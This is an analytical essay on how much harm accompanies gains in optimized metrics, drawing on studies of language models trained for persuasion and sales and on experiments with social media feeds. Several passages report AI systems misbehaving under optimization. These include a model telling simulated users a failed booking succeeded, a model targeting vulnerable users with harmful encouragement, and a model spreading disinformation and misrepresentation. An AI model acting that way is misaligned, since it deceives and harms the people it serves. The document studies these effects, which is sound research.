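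Greater capability can also bring an abrupt change. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies of different sizes to control a car joining a highway, with average traffic speed as the proxy. The smaller policies let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast while lengthening the average commute. Tests on the smaller policies would have missed the problem. Similarly, in Egashira's experiment, the checker's initial error rate did not predict the collapse of the arithmetic models that learned to write "python". Both experiments measured performance on the intended task, so they are only indirect evidence that a separate harm can increase as abruptly.

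A KL limit caps such jumps, but the cap is usually too high to be useful. By a standard inequality that Wahi applies to proxy errors, the share of harmful outputs cannot rise by more than √(KL/2). Using this inequality to keep the rise within one percentage point would require a limit of 0.0002 nats. The three-point rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts could occur with a divergence of only 0.02 nats.

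A better precaution is to draw many samples from the starting model and read the ones with the highest proxy scores. In Gans's example, the highest-scoring of 500 samples would almost always be C, so the developer would find the problem before training. But this check covers only outputs that the starting model produces often enough to sample, and reinforcement learning can make much rarer ones common. The developer therefore also needs to measure harm during training, with closely spaced checkpoints when the proxy's gains slow down, which in Gans's example happened just as C began to replace A.

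## Language models trained to win sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou measured harm only before and after training, but they trained two models on three tasks with two methods. Their results show how much the harm per unit of metric gain can vary between similar experiments.

A model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 of these source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty different people, who chose between competing versions of each pitch, speech or post. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the writing model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

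The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 points. Each harm figure is the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three checks. The rate is points of harm per point of gain.

| Model and task | Gain | Harm | Before | After | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
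| Llama, sales | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, elections | 3.04 | Populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, elections | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| Llama, elections | 4.87 | Populism | 23.02 | 24.97 | 0.40 |
| Llama, elections | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.03 |
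| Llama, social media | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 | harm fell |
| Llama, social media | 2.43 | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Qwen's disinformation on social media and Llama's populism in elections increased by almost the same amount per unit of metric gain, 0.42 and 0.40, although their relative increases were 188.6% and 8.5%.

Qwen's rate is much better supported than Llama's. If each test item is treated as one independent contest, and the errors in gain and harm are independent, Fieller's method gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 for Qwen and −0.4 to 1.7 for Llama. Llama's rise from 23% to 25% in about a thousand speeches is well within sampling error, but Qwen's rise from under 2% to nearly 5% is too large to be explained that way. Comparing speeches about the same candidate would probably narrow Llama's interval, but this can't be done from the published percentages.

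Rejection fine-tuning gave Qwen a smaller gain on social media, 5.44 points, with 2.31 points of added disinformation. That is also a rate of 0.42 points of disinformation per point of gain, and the further gain from text feedback came at a rate of 0.40. These models came from two different methods, not successive checkpoints of one run, so the similar rates don't show that harm rises in a straight line with gain during training. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gain and harm in eight of ten combinations of model and harm. Each combination has only the original model and two trained ones, so these correlations are weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

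### Tiny gains and falling harms

Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's win rate in sales by only 0.08 points, while misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more flagged pitches in 1,024. The resulting exchange rate of 6.5 is by far the highest in the experiment. Even if all twenty simulated customers judged every product and voted independently, the standard error of the win rate would be about 0.35 points, more than four times the gain.

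El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience. The same model and method gained 3.99 points in sales, and misrepresentation rose by 0.10 points. The increase in misrepresentation per point of sales gained fell from 6.5 to about 0.03, although the two increases in misrepresentation differed by only 0.4 points. These results don't show that one audience made Qwen hundreds of times more deceptive per sale.

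In Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell by 2.25 points as the win rate rose, but unsafe encouragement (posts that glamorize dangerous or illegal acts) rose by 0.39 points. Measuring only disinformation would make the training look harmless. Qwen and Llama started with very different levels of disinformation but ended with fairly similar ones, 4.79% and 5.53%. Perhaps the simulated users preferred a similar style from both, though two models are too few to tell.

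### Gains and harms from different models

El and Zou write in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different trained versions. The version trained with rejection fine-tuning gained 6.26 points in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise occurred in the version trained with text feedback, which gained 5.93 points.

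The election figures combine results from two models and two methods. The 4.9% gain in vote share is from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's increases were 26.2% in disinformation and 8.5% in populism. The social media figures are the only set in the abstract that comes from a single trained version, Qwen with text feedback. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, has the same pairings of gains and harms.

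These mismatches change the calculated harm per point of gain. Dividing Qwen's 3.32 points of added populism by Llama's 4.87-point gain gives 0.68, but the rates calculated within each model are 0.40 for Llama and 1.38 for Qwen. In sales, the mixed pair gives 0.05, which is close to the rate for text feedback but more than twice the 0.02 for the version that made the 6.26-point gain. Mixing can also understate harm, as Llama's election disinformation rose by more than the abstract suggests. A rate is meaningful only if the gain and the harm come from the same model, trained by the same method for the same audience.

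An "increase in sales" of 6.3% means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time. It is not an estimate of how many more products a shop would sell.

### What the simulations can support

GPT-4o flagged a post as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source article. This test would flag a correct figure that the model writing the post had learned elsewhere, but miss a false accusation that contained no number. For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment, but count it as harmful because it tends to oversimplify issues, erode trust and divide people. Readers who disagree would leave populism out of the exchange rate.

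People checked 20 examples for each kind of harm. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 in every category except unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that people considered unsafe. These samples are too small to show whether GPT-4o's error rates changed after training.

The first simulated audience included fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The second had more ordinary profiles, which listed age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Some results held up well with the second audience. Qwen with text feedback gained 5.70 points on social media while disinformation rose 2.09 points, or 0.37 points for each point gained, and populism rose in all four trained models. But election disinformation did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell in three of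 the four models.

The scores of the original models, which had not learned from either audience, give a rough idea of the noise. Llama's rate of social media disinformation was 7.78% in the first set of experiments and 5.86% in the second, and its rate of populism was 23.02% and then 20.87%. Differences of about two points can apparently arise without any training, so a change of that size is weak evidence on its own that training had an effect.

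The human test of Llama's sales pitches is stronger evidence for the metric gain than for the amount of harm per unit of gain. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products, and the trained model's advantage of 6.2 points was close to its advantage in simulation. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although many concerned the same products. The participants saw the two pitches without the original product description, so they could not tell which claims a model had invented.

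Both models in the main experiments had only 8 billion parameters. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini, which won 58.1% of sales contests after rejection fine-tuning, but they report only its gains. The results therefore don't show how much harm accompanies each unit of gain in a more capable model.

### Persuasion tested on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in a much larger study, in which language models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. The persuasive effect was the difference in average agreement between people who had talked with a persuading model and a control group. GPT-4o with web search judged the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its scores correlated well with those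 of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

One method, best-of-n sampling, used a reward model trained on earlier conversations to choose the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness from at least 12 candidates. In two Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Accuracy therefore fell by about 0.96 points for each point of persuasion gained.

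This loss of accuracy was probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but persuasion did not improve. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points with no clear effect on persuasion. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them more information, so a method that encouraged more claims without lowering their accuracy might produce much less inaccuracy for each unit of persuasion gained.

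The measured harm also depends on how many claims a model makes, not only on the share that are inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The share of inaccurate claims would rise from 16.0% to 29.7%, and the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1, so a person would hear roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9. For each additional point of persuasion, the share of inaccurate claims would rise by 2.1 percentage points, and a person would hear almost one more inaccurate claim per conversation.

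The trade-off was steeper between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower, which is about 3.6 points lower accuracy for each point of higher persuasiveness. OpenAI did not disclose how it had changed the training, so this comparison does not measure the effect of optimizing for persuasion.

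### Harm over the course of optimization

Before these experiments, researchers had compared reward with harm in MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text-based adventure games in which an agent earns points for achievements. Annotations on 572,322 scenes record harms such as deception, killing and seeking power (Pan 2026, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*). Agents trained to maximize points behaved less ethically than agents that chose actions at random. Simple interventions, such as an instruction to behave morally, reduced the harm.

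Pan plots reward against harm reduction for different agents, and one could plot metric against harm for checkpoints in a similar way. But Pan's plot compares finished agents rather than checkpoints, and the games determine part of the trade-off. For example, one achievement is to kill a character called Renfrew, so an agent cannot earn those points without doing harm. Real selling and campaigning usually offer more ways to succeed honestly.

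In another experiment, Pan had GPT-4 revise social media posts over several rounds, using feedback on which posts were more engaging. Engagement and toxicity both rose with the number of rounds, even when Pan instructed GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts. This happened without retraining, so harm can accumulate through repeated revision as well as through training.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tracked harmful behaviour during training. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on conversations that simulated users had rated especially good or bad. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one task, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

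In a therapy task, Williams and colleagues made only some users vulnerable to harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and target them while treating the others properly. Averaging harm per unit of metric gain over all users can make such harm look minor. If a model harmed half of this 2%, the harm rate would rise by 50 percentage points among vulnerable users but by one point across all users. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often showed no problem.

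Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these tasks and tracked reward and harm over 300 training steps in 11 models. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement or political flattery. Another language model scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 10. The main measure was how much more harmful the replies to that half were than the replies to the other half.

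In the therapy task, harm from Qwen1.5 4B did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply and passed that of the two smaller Qwen models. A developer who checked only the first half would have found almost no added harm per unit of reward gained and might have kept training. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions ended with about the same reward as the 4-billion version but much less harm.

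Larger models were safer in the therapy task but more harmful when giving general advice or discussing politics. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of this difference to the setting. The therapy instructions gave the model a cautious role and described the user's vulnerability, while in the advice task the model had to infer from writing style which users wanted validation. Larger models were better at responding to both kinds of cues.

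What earned the reward also mattered. In the political task, the harm score alone explained 65% of the variation in reward for users who wanted agreement. In the therapy task it explained only 5%, and replies that asked the user questions tended to earn more. If harmless habits like this can raise the reward, it can increase without more harm.

MACHIAVELLI scores from before training had almost no correlation with later harm in the therapy and advice tasks, and only a weak one in politics. Initial replies also predicted later harm poorly, since the 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all started with no measured difference in harm between the two groups of users. These results come from simulated users, and the judge scored therapy and advice replies as less harmful than human annotators did. But it ranked replies about as consistently as a human annotator, so the measured changes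 in harm during training are more reliable than the absolute levels.

Evidence from a live product also suggests that harm can increase with stronger optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 4% with moderate training for users' "Love" reactions and by 16% with stronger training.

Training does not always change harm much. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a model that deceived in 21% of cases before training, 23–25% after training that favoured the business it represented, and 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. Fifty steps of online reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change. Such training therefore does not always make a model deceptive quickly, but fifty steps may be too few to rule out a later rise.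 Qwen1.5 4B also showed no increase in harm after fifty steps in the therapy task.

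## Audits and field experiments on recommender systems

Experiments with simulated users can't show how a feed affects real people. Many researchers have studied real feeds, but few of their designs can estimate how much harm a ranking change causes per unit of engagement gained. That estimate requires randomly assigning people to the changed or unchanged ranking and measuring both engagement and harm in each group. If people choose their own feeds, any difference between the groups may reflect who chose each feed rather than the effect of the ranking.

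### What each method can identify

Automated test accounts follow a script and record what a platform recommends. If two accounts behave identically except that one lingers on diet videos, any lasting difference in their recommendations shows how the algorithm responds to lingering. This method measures neither engagement nor harm to a user, because the script decides what the accounts watch and no person is there to be upset or misled.

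Donated data come from people who hand over their viewing histories or let software record their feeds. They show what real people saw and did, but not why they saw it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of YouTube. Many people blamed its recommendations for leading viewers to extreme political channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through their own subscriptions or links on other sites.

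A browser extension can reorder, hide or add posts before they appear on the screen. Researchers can switch it on for a random group, log how long everyone spends on the site and survey them, without the platform's permission. But extensions don't work in mobile apps, where most people use social media, and they can rearrange only posts that the platform has already sent or that the researchers supply.

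Experiments run with a platform's cooperation cover phone use, draw on all of its posts and can include far more people, but the company decides which experiments to allow and which data to share. Companies also run such experiments constantly for their own purposes, as Facebook's internal experiments show. A cheaper alternative is to pay people to switch to a setting the platform already offers, such as a chronological feed.

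### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets in mixed order. The engagement feed's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Participants valued the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18.

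These figures are evidence of harm, but they don't show how much harm came with each unit of engagement gained, because Milli and colleagues did not measure engagement. They cite Twitter's internal experiments, in which the engagement feed increased time on the platform. Dividing the harm figures by that increase would combine people's reactions to single tweets with the habits of different users over a longer period.

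Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that ranked by stated preferences instead of engagement would therefore still be using a proxy that misses a harm. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack the other side, those attacks became much rarer, and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own party. Because each ranking drew on so few tweets, this result is only a rough guide to what a platform could achieve.

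### Switching the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Affective polarization, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, did not measurably change.

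Dividing the two effects gives 0.86 standard deviations of political change per standard deviation of engagement. If the errors are independent, Fieller's method gives an interval of about 0.2 to 4.3. It is debatable whether this ratio is a rate of harm. Someone who objects to any platform changing its users' opinions would count a shift in either direction as harm, but someone concerned only with hostility between the parties would find no clear harm.

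For people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and engagement fell by only 0.06 (interval −0.12 to 0.01). Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. The harm per unit of engagement can therefore depend on whether the algorithm is being switched on or off. A platform that tested its algorithm only by switching it off would find no political effect and might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never had one.

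The best-known null results on political attitudes come from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. People spent substantially less time on both platforms, but their polarization and other political attitudes did not detectably change. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on polarization. Another experiment removed reshared posts and also found no measurable effect on polarization.

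The chronological-feed experiment could not detect lasting effects of the algorithm, because both groups had already used it, possibly for years. Its apparent result, that the algorithm added a lot of engagement and little or no polarization, therefore excludes any such effects. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison was not with Facebook's usual feed.

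### The price of hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) changed only how much toxic text people saw, whereas switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them for six weeks. A classifier estimated what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. It hid 6.6% of all content, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

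The table shows the effects on each person's daily use. The toxic share is the percentage of displayed content that scored above 0.3, and the last two columns divide the losses by the fall in that share.

| Platform | Fall in toxic share (points) | Minutes lost | Ads lost | Minutes lost per point | Ads lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3.3 | 1.31 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Twitter | 6.9 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
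| YouTube | 5.3 | 0.61 | not measured | 0.12 | – |

Time spent on Facebook fell by 9%, or about 24 seconds per person per day for each point of toxicity removed, and ad views fell by 27%. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, the lost ad views were worth about 1.5 cents per person per day, or half a cent per point.

These ratios are engagement lost per unit of harmful content removed, the reverse of the exchange rates in earlier sections. Dividing by toxicity keeps the intervals bounded, because the experimenters controlled toxicity directly and the denominator is therefore large and well measured. If we treat the fall in toxicity as exact, the interval is 0.16 to 0.64 minutes per point for Facebook and −0.23 to 0.34 for Twitter, so hiding toxic tweets may not have reduced time spent on Twitter. These intervals may be too narrow. When the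 researchers switched to a method that groups errors by person, the effect on their overall index of engagement across the three platforms was significant only at the 10% level.

These are all average rates for a single threshold. Hiding only posts that scored above 0.8 might have removed the worst abuse with little loss of engagement, or it might have caused most of the loss. A second treatment group with a different threshold would have helped show which.

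Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that people did not spend less time on Facebook when Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content they saw, so changing an optimized feed does not always reduce the time people spend on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. That suggests toxicity itself attracts engagement.

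The toxic share measures exposure rather than harm. In the survey experiment, people seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but profanity made no clear difference, and they found the profane post more entertaining. Removing a point of hateful content may therefore do more good than removing a point of profanity, although both count equally in the table. A survey at the end of the browser experiment found no significant effect on well-being, though only about half of the participants answered it.

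People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. This offset most of the estimated 2.3 minutes lost on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Total social media use therefore fell much less than use of those three platforms, and people may have seen some of the toxicity they avoided there on other sites.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

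Toxicity is easy to classify, but a politely worded post can encourage contempt for political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed several of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. In July and August 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with a browser extension for ten days. After three days, the extension started moving such posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

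Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those shown fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those shown more ended 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). In surveys placed in the feed, anger also changed by about 5 points out of 100, but no effect on emotions was detectable the day after the experiment.

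The two effects are similar in size, although one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more. Per percent change in exposure, the increase therefore had about four and a half times as much effect as the decrease. This might mean that hostile posts do more damage once a feed already contains many of them. But the added posts agreed with the reader's politics, while the extension demoted hostile posts from both sides. The intervals are also wide enough that the effects per percent could be much more similar.

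Piccardi and colleagues originally found no significant change in engagement. The share of posts that people liked fell from 4.96% to 4.15% in the group with fewer hostile posts and rose from 4.48% to 5.46% in the group with more. Dividing the changes in warmth by these differences gives 2.6 and 2.5 degrees per percentage point. The two ratios are similar, but neither difference in likes was statistically significant, so Fieller's method would give an unbounded interval for each.

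In the results published in *Science* in 2025, by contrast, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog and The Decoder. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. By these results, reducing hostility lowered total likes but slightly raised engagement per post.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If so, a platform might be able to replace hostile political posts with moderate ones without losing much engagement.

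### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several ways of promoting better posts. Their browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users for about six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people at random to a control group or one of five ranking algorithms. Each person got the same ranker on all three platforms:

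- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about the parties, such as a Democratic politician rejecting a policy popular with Democrats.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats.
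- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. One component, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, shrank by about 1.5 degrees, though this change alone was significant only at the 10% level. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browsers the extension could observe, so these changes were around 7% on Facebook and 11% on the other two.

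The data do not show which platform was responsible for the 1.5-degree improvement, because polarization is a trait of a person and each person's feeds changed on all three platforms at once. Dividing the 1.5 degrees by the minutes lost gives about 4 degrees per minute on Facebook and 7.6 on Reddit, but each ratio is valid only if that platform produced the whole improvement. On X there was no trade-off, because time rose while polarization fell.

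Adding the platforms together doesn't solve the problem. Stray and colleagues estimate that total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which would give a ratio of about 8 degrees per minute. But that loss is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the interval for the ratio is unbounded. The total also hides what matters most to the companies, which is that X would gain from such a change and Facebook would lose.

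The pooled time effects also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. On every platform they match a separate estimate for the two bridging rankers to within 0.001 minutes, whereas a simple average of the five rankers' effects would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people only with others at the same stage of the study on the same date. The bridging rankers started in early September and the rest a month later, and the model assigns the control group the September start. The polarization figure comes from a simpler model that covers all five rankers. A ratio of the polarization and time effects would therefore combine the effects of different treatments, much as El and Zou's abstract pairs gains and harms from different language models.

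Reporting results separately for each ranker avoids this. In the table, polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
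| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

On X, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks better than the existing feed on both measures, while *Diverse Approval* reduced the time users spent without a clear benefit. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its business and society. X's published formula did not directly reward total time spent, which may be why a different ranking could increase it.

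The overall user experience index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. It combines questions about whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, had a bad experience or seen content they considered bad for the world. *Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest decline in user experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people and that posts contradicting their beliefs can be unpleasant to read. A ratio of polarization to time would not include this decline in user experience.

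The study found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much opponents support violence. News knowledge did not improve, even with *Add News*. General trust in other people rose slightly.

The fall in polarization is uncertain. Its p-value is about 0.02, and polarization was one of ten primary outcomes that Stray and colleagues had named in advance. If the ten were independent and none had really changed, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. Only 40% of participants completed the final survey. But the estimates for all five rankers point in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size by another method.

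It's also unclear how much of the change is an improvement. The index falls if people feel warmer towards the other party or cooler towards their own. The estimates suggest that each contributed about half, though neither effect is statistically significant alone. Someone who worries about hostility might count only the warmer feelings as a reduction in harm, which would roughly halve the benefit per minute lost.

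### When only one person's feed changes

All of these experiments changed participants' feeds but left nearly everyone else's the same, so the people who write posts had no reason to write differently. If a platform demoted outrage for everyone, politicians, journalists and influencers who rely on it would lose part of their audience, and some would probably change their style. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than the experiments did.

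Creators could also exploit the new ranking by writing posts that only imitate the compassion and curiosity its classifier rewards. Six months may be enough for readers to settle into a changed feed, but a browser extension with a few thousand users reaches too few people to give creators a reason to change their posts, however long the test lasts.

Readers affect one another too. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic content, participants' own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. The results don't include the benefit to people who read those posts. If everyone had the filter, there would be less toxic content to hide.

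The loss of engagement could also change. It might be smaller if every platform hid toxic posts, because the participants who moved to sites where the extension hid nothing would have fewer alternatives. But time spent could fall further if creators responded with duller posts. Milli and colleagues note that even a chronological feed reflects the algorithm's past influence on what people write and whom they follow, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed can understate the algorithm's effect.

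To include these effects, an experiment would have to change the feeds of whole communities or countries and compare them with similar ones, because people mostly read posts by members of their own community and write for them. Only a platform can do this on a large scale.

### What European audits must test

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including how their recommender systems contribute. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

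At least once a year, the platform must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met these and other duties under the Act. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform must publish the audit report and the results of its risk assessment.

Such an audit tests compliance with the law, which doesn't require an exchange rate between harm and engagement. A platform has to identify a risk and respond to it, but it doesn't have to publish how much engagement it lost by responding, or how much harm came with an earlier gain in engagement. All of the ratios in this section come from academic experiments, not from these audits or risk assessments.

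The Act also lets approved researchers study systemic risks by requesting internal data, which could include the results of a platform's own randomized tests. Researchers could use those results to calculate harm per unit of engagement gained only if the company had measured a harm as well as engagement in the same groups of users.

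## How companies have weighed gains against harm at launch

Companies sometimes measure engagement and harm in the same experiment, and leaked documents and court filings have made some of their results public. When a company tests several versions of a change and launches one, its choice implies how much of the metric it will give up to avoid one more unit of harm.

Suppose a social media company tests a filter that demotes harmful posts, with these invented results.

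| Version | Change in sessions | Harmful posts among those viewed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 10% |
| Light | −0.1% | 8% |
| Medium | −0.5% | 6% |
| Strong | −1.5% | 5% |

If the company launches the light filter, it gives up 0.1% of sessions (visits to the app) to remove two points of harmful posts, so it must value removing a point at 0.05% of sessions or more. It has turned down the medium filter, which would remove two more points but lose another 0.4% of sessions, so it must value removing a point at no more than 0.2%. Launching the medium filter would instead imply a value between 0.2% and 1% of sessions per point.

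In general, let M be the metric and H the harm, and suppose the company picks the version with the highest M − λH, where λ is the price. If it picks version A over a version B that has a lower metric but less harm, then

λ ≤ (M_A − M_B) / (H_A − H_B)

If a company picks A over a version with a higher metric and more harm, that choice gives a lower bound in the same way. Both bounds are inverses of marginal exchange rates.

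This reasoning assumes that the company based its decision only on these measurements. If it rejected a filter for catching too many harmless posts, or out of fear of a political backlash, it may seem willing to give up less to reduce harm than it really is. The bounds also depend on which versions the company tested. If it had tested only the light version, launching it would show only that the company would accept a metric loss of at least 0.05% per unit of harm avoided.

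### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the news feed, in experiments it called "P(Bad for the World)".

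The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. Staff wrote in an internal summary that the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version did, but it reduced neither sessions nor time spent, and Facebook approved it.

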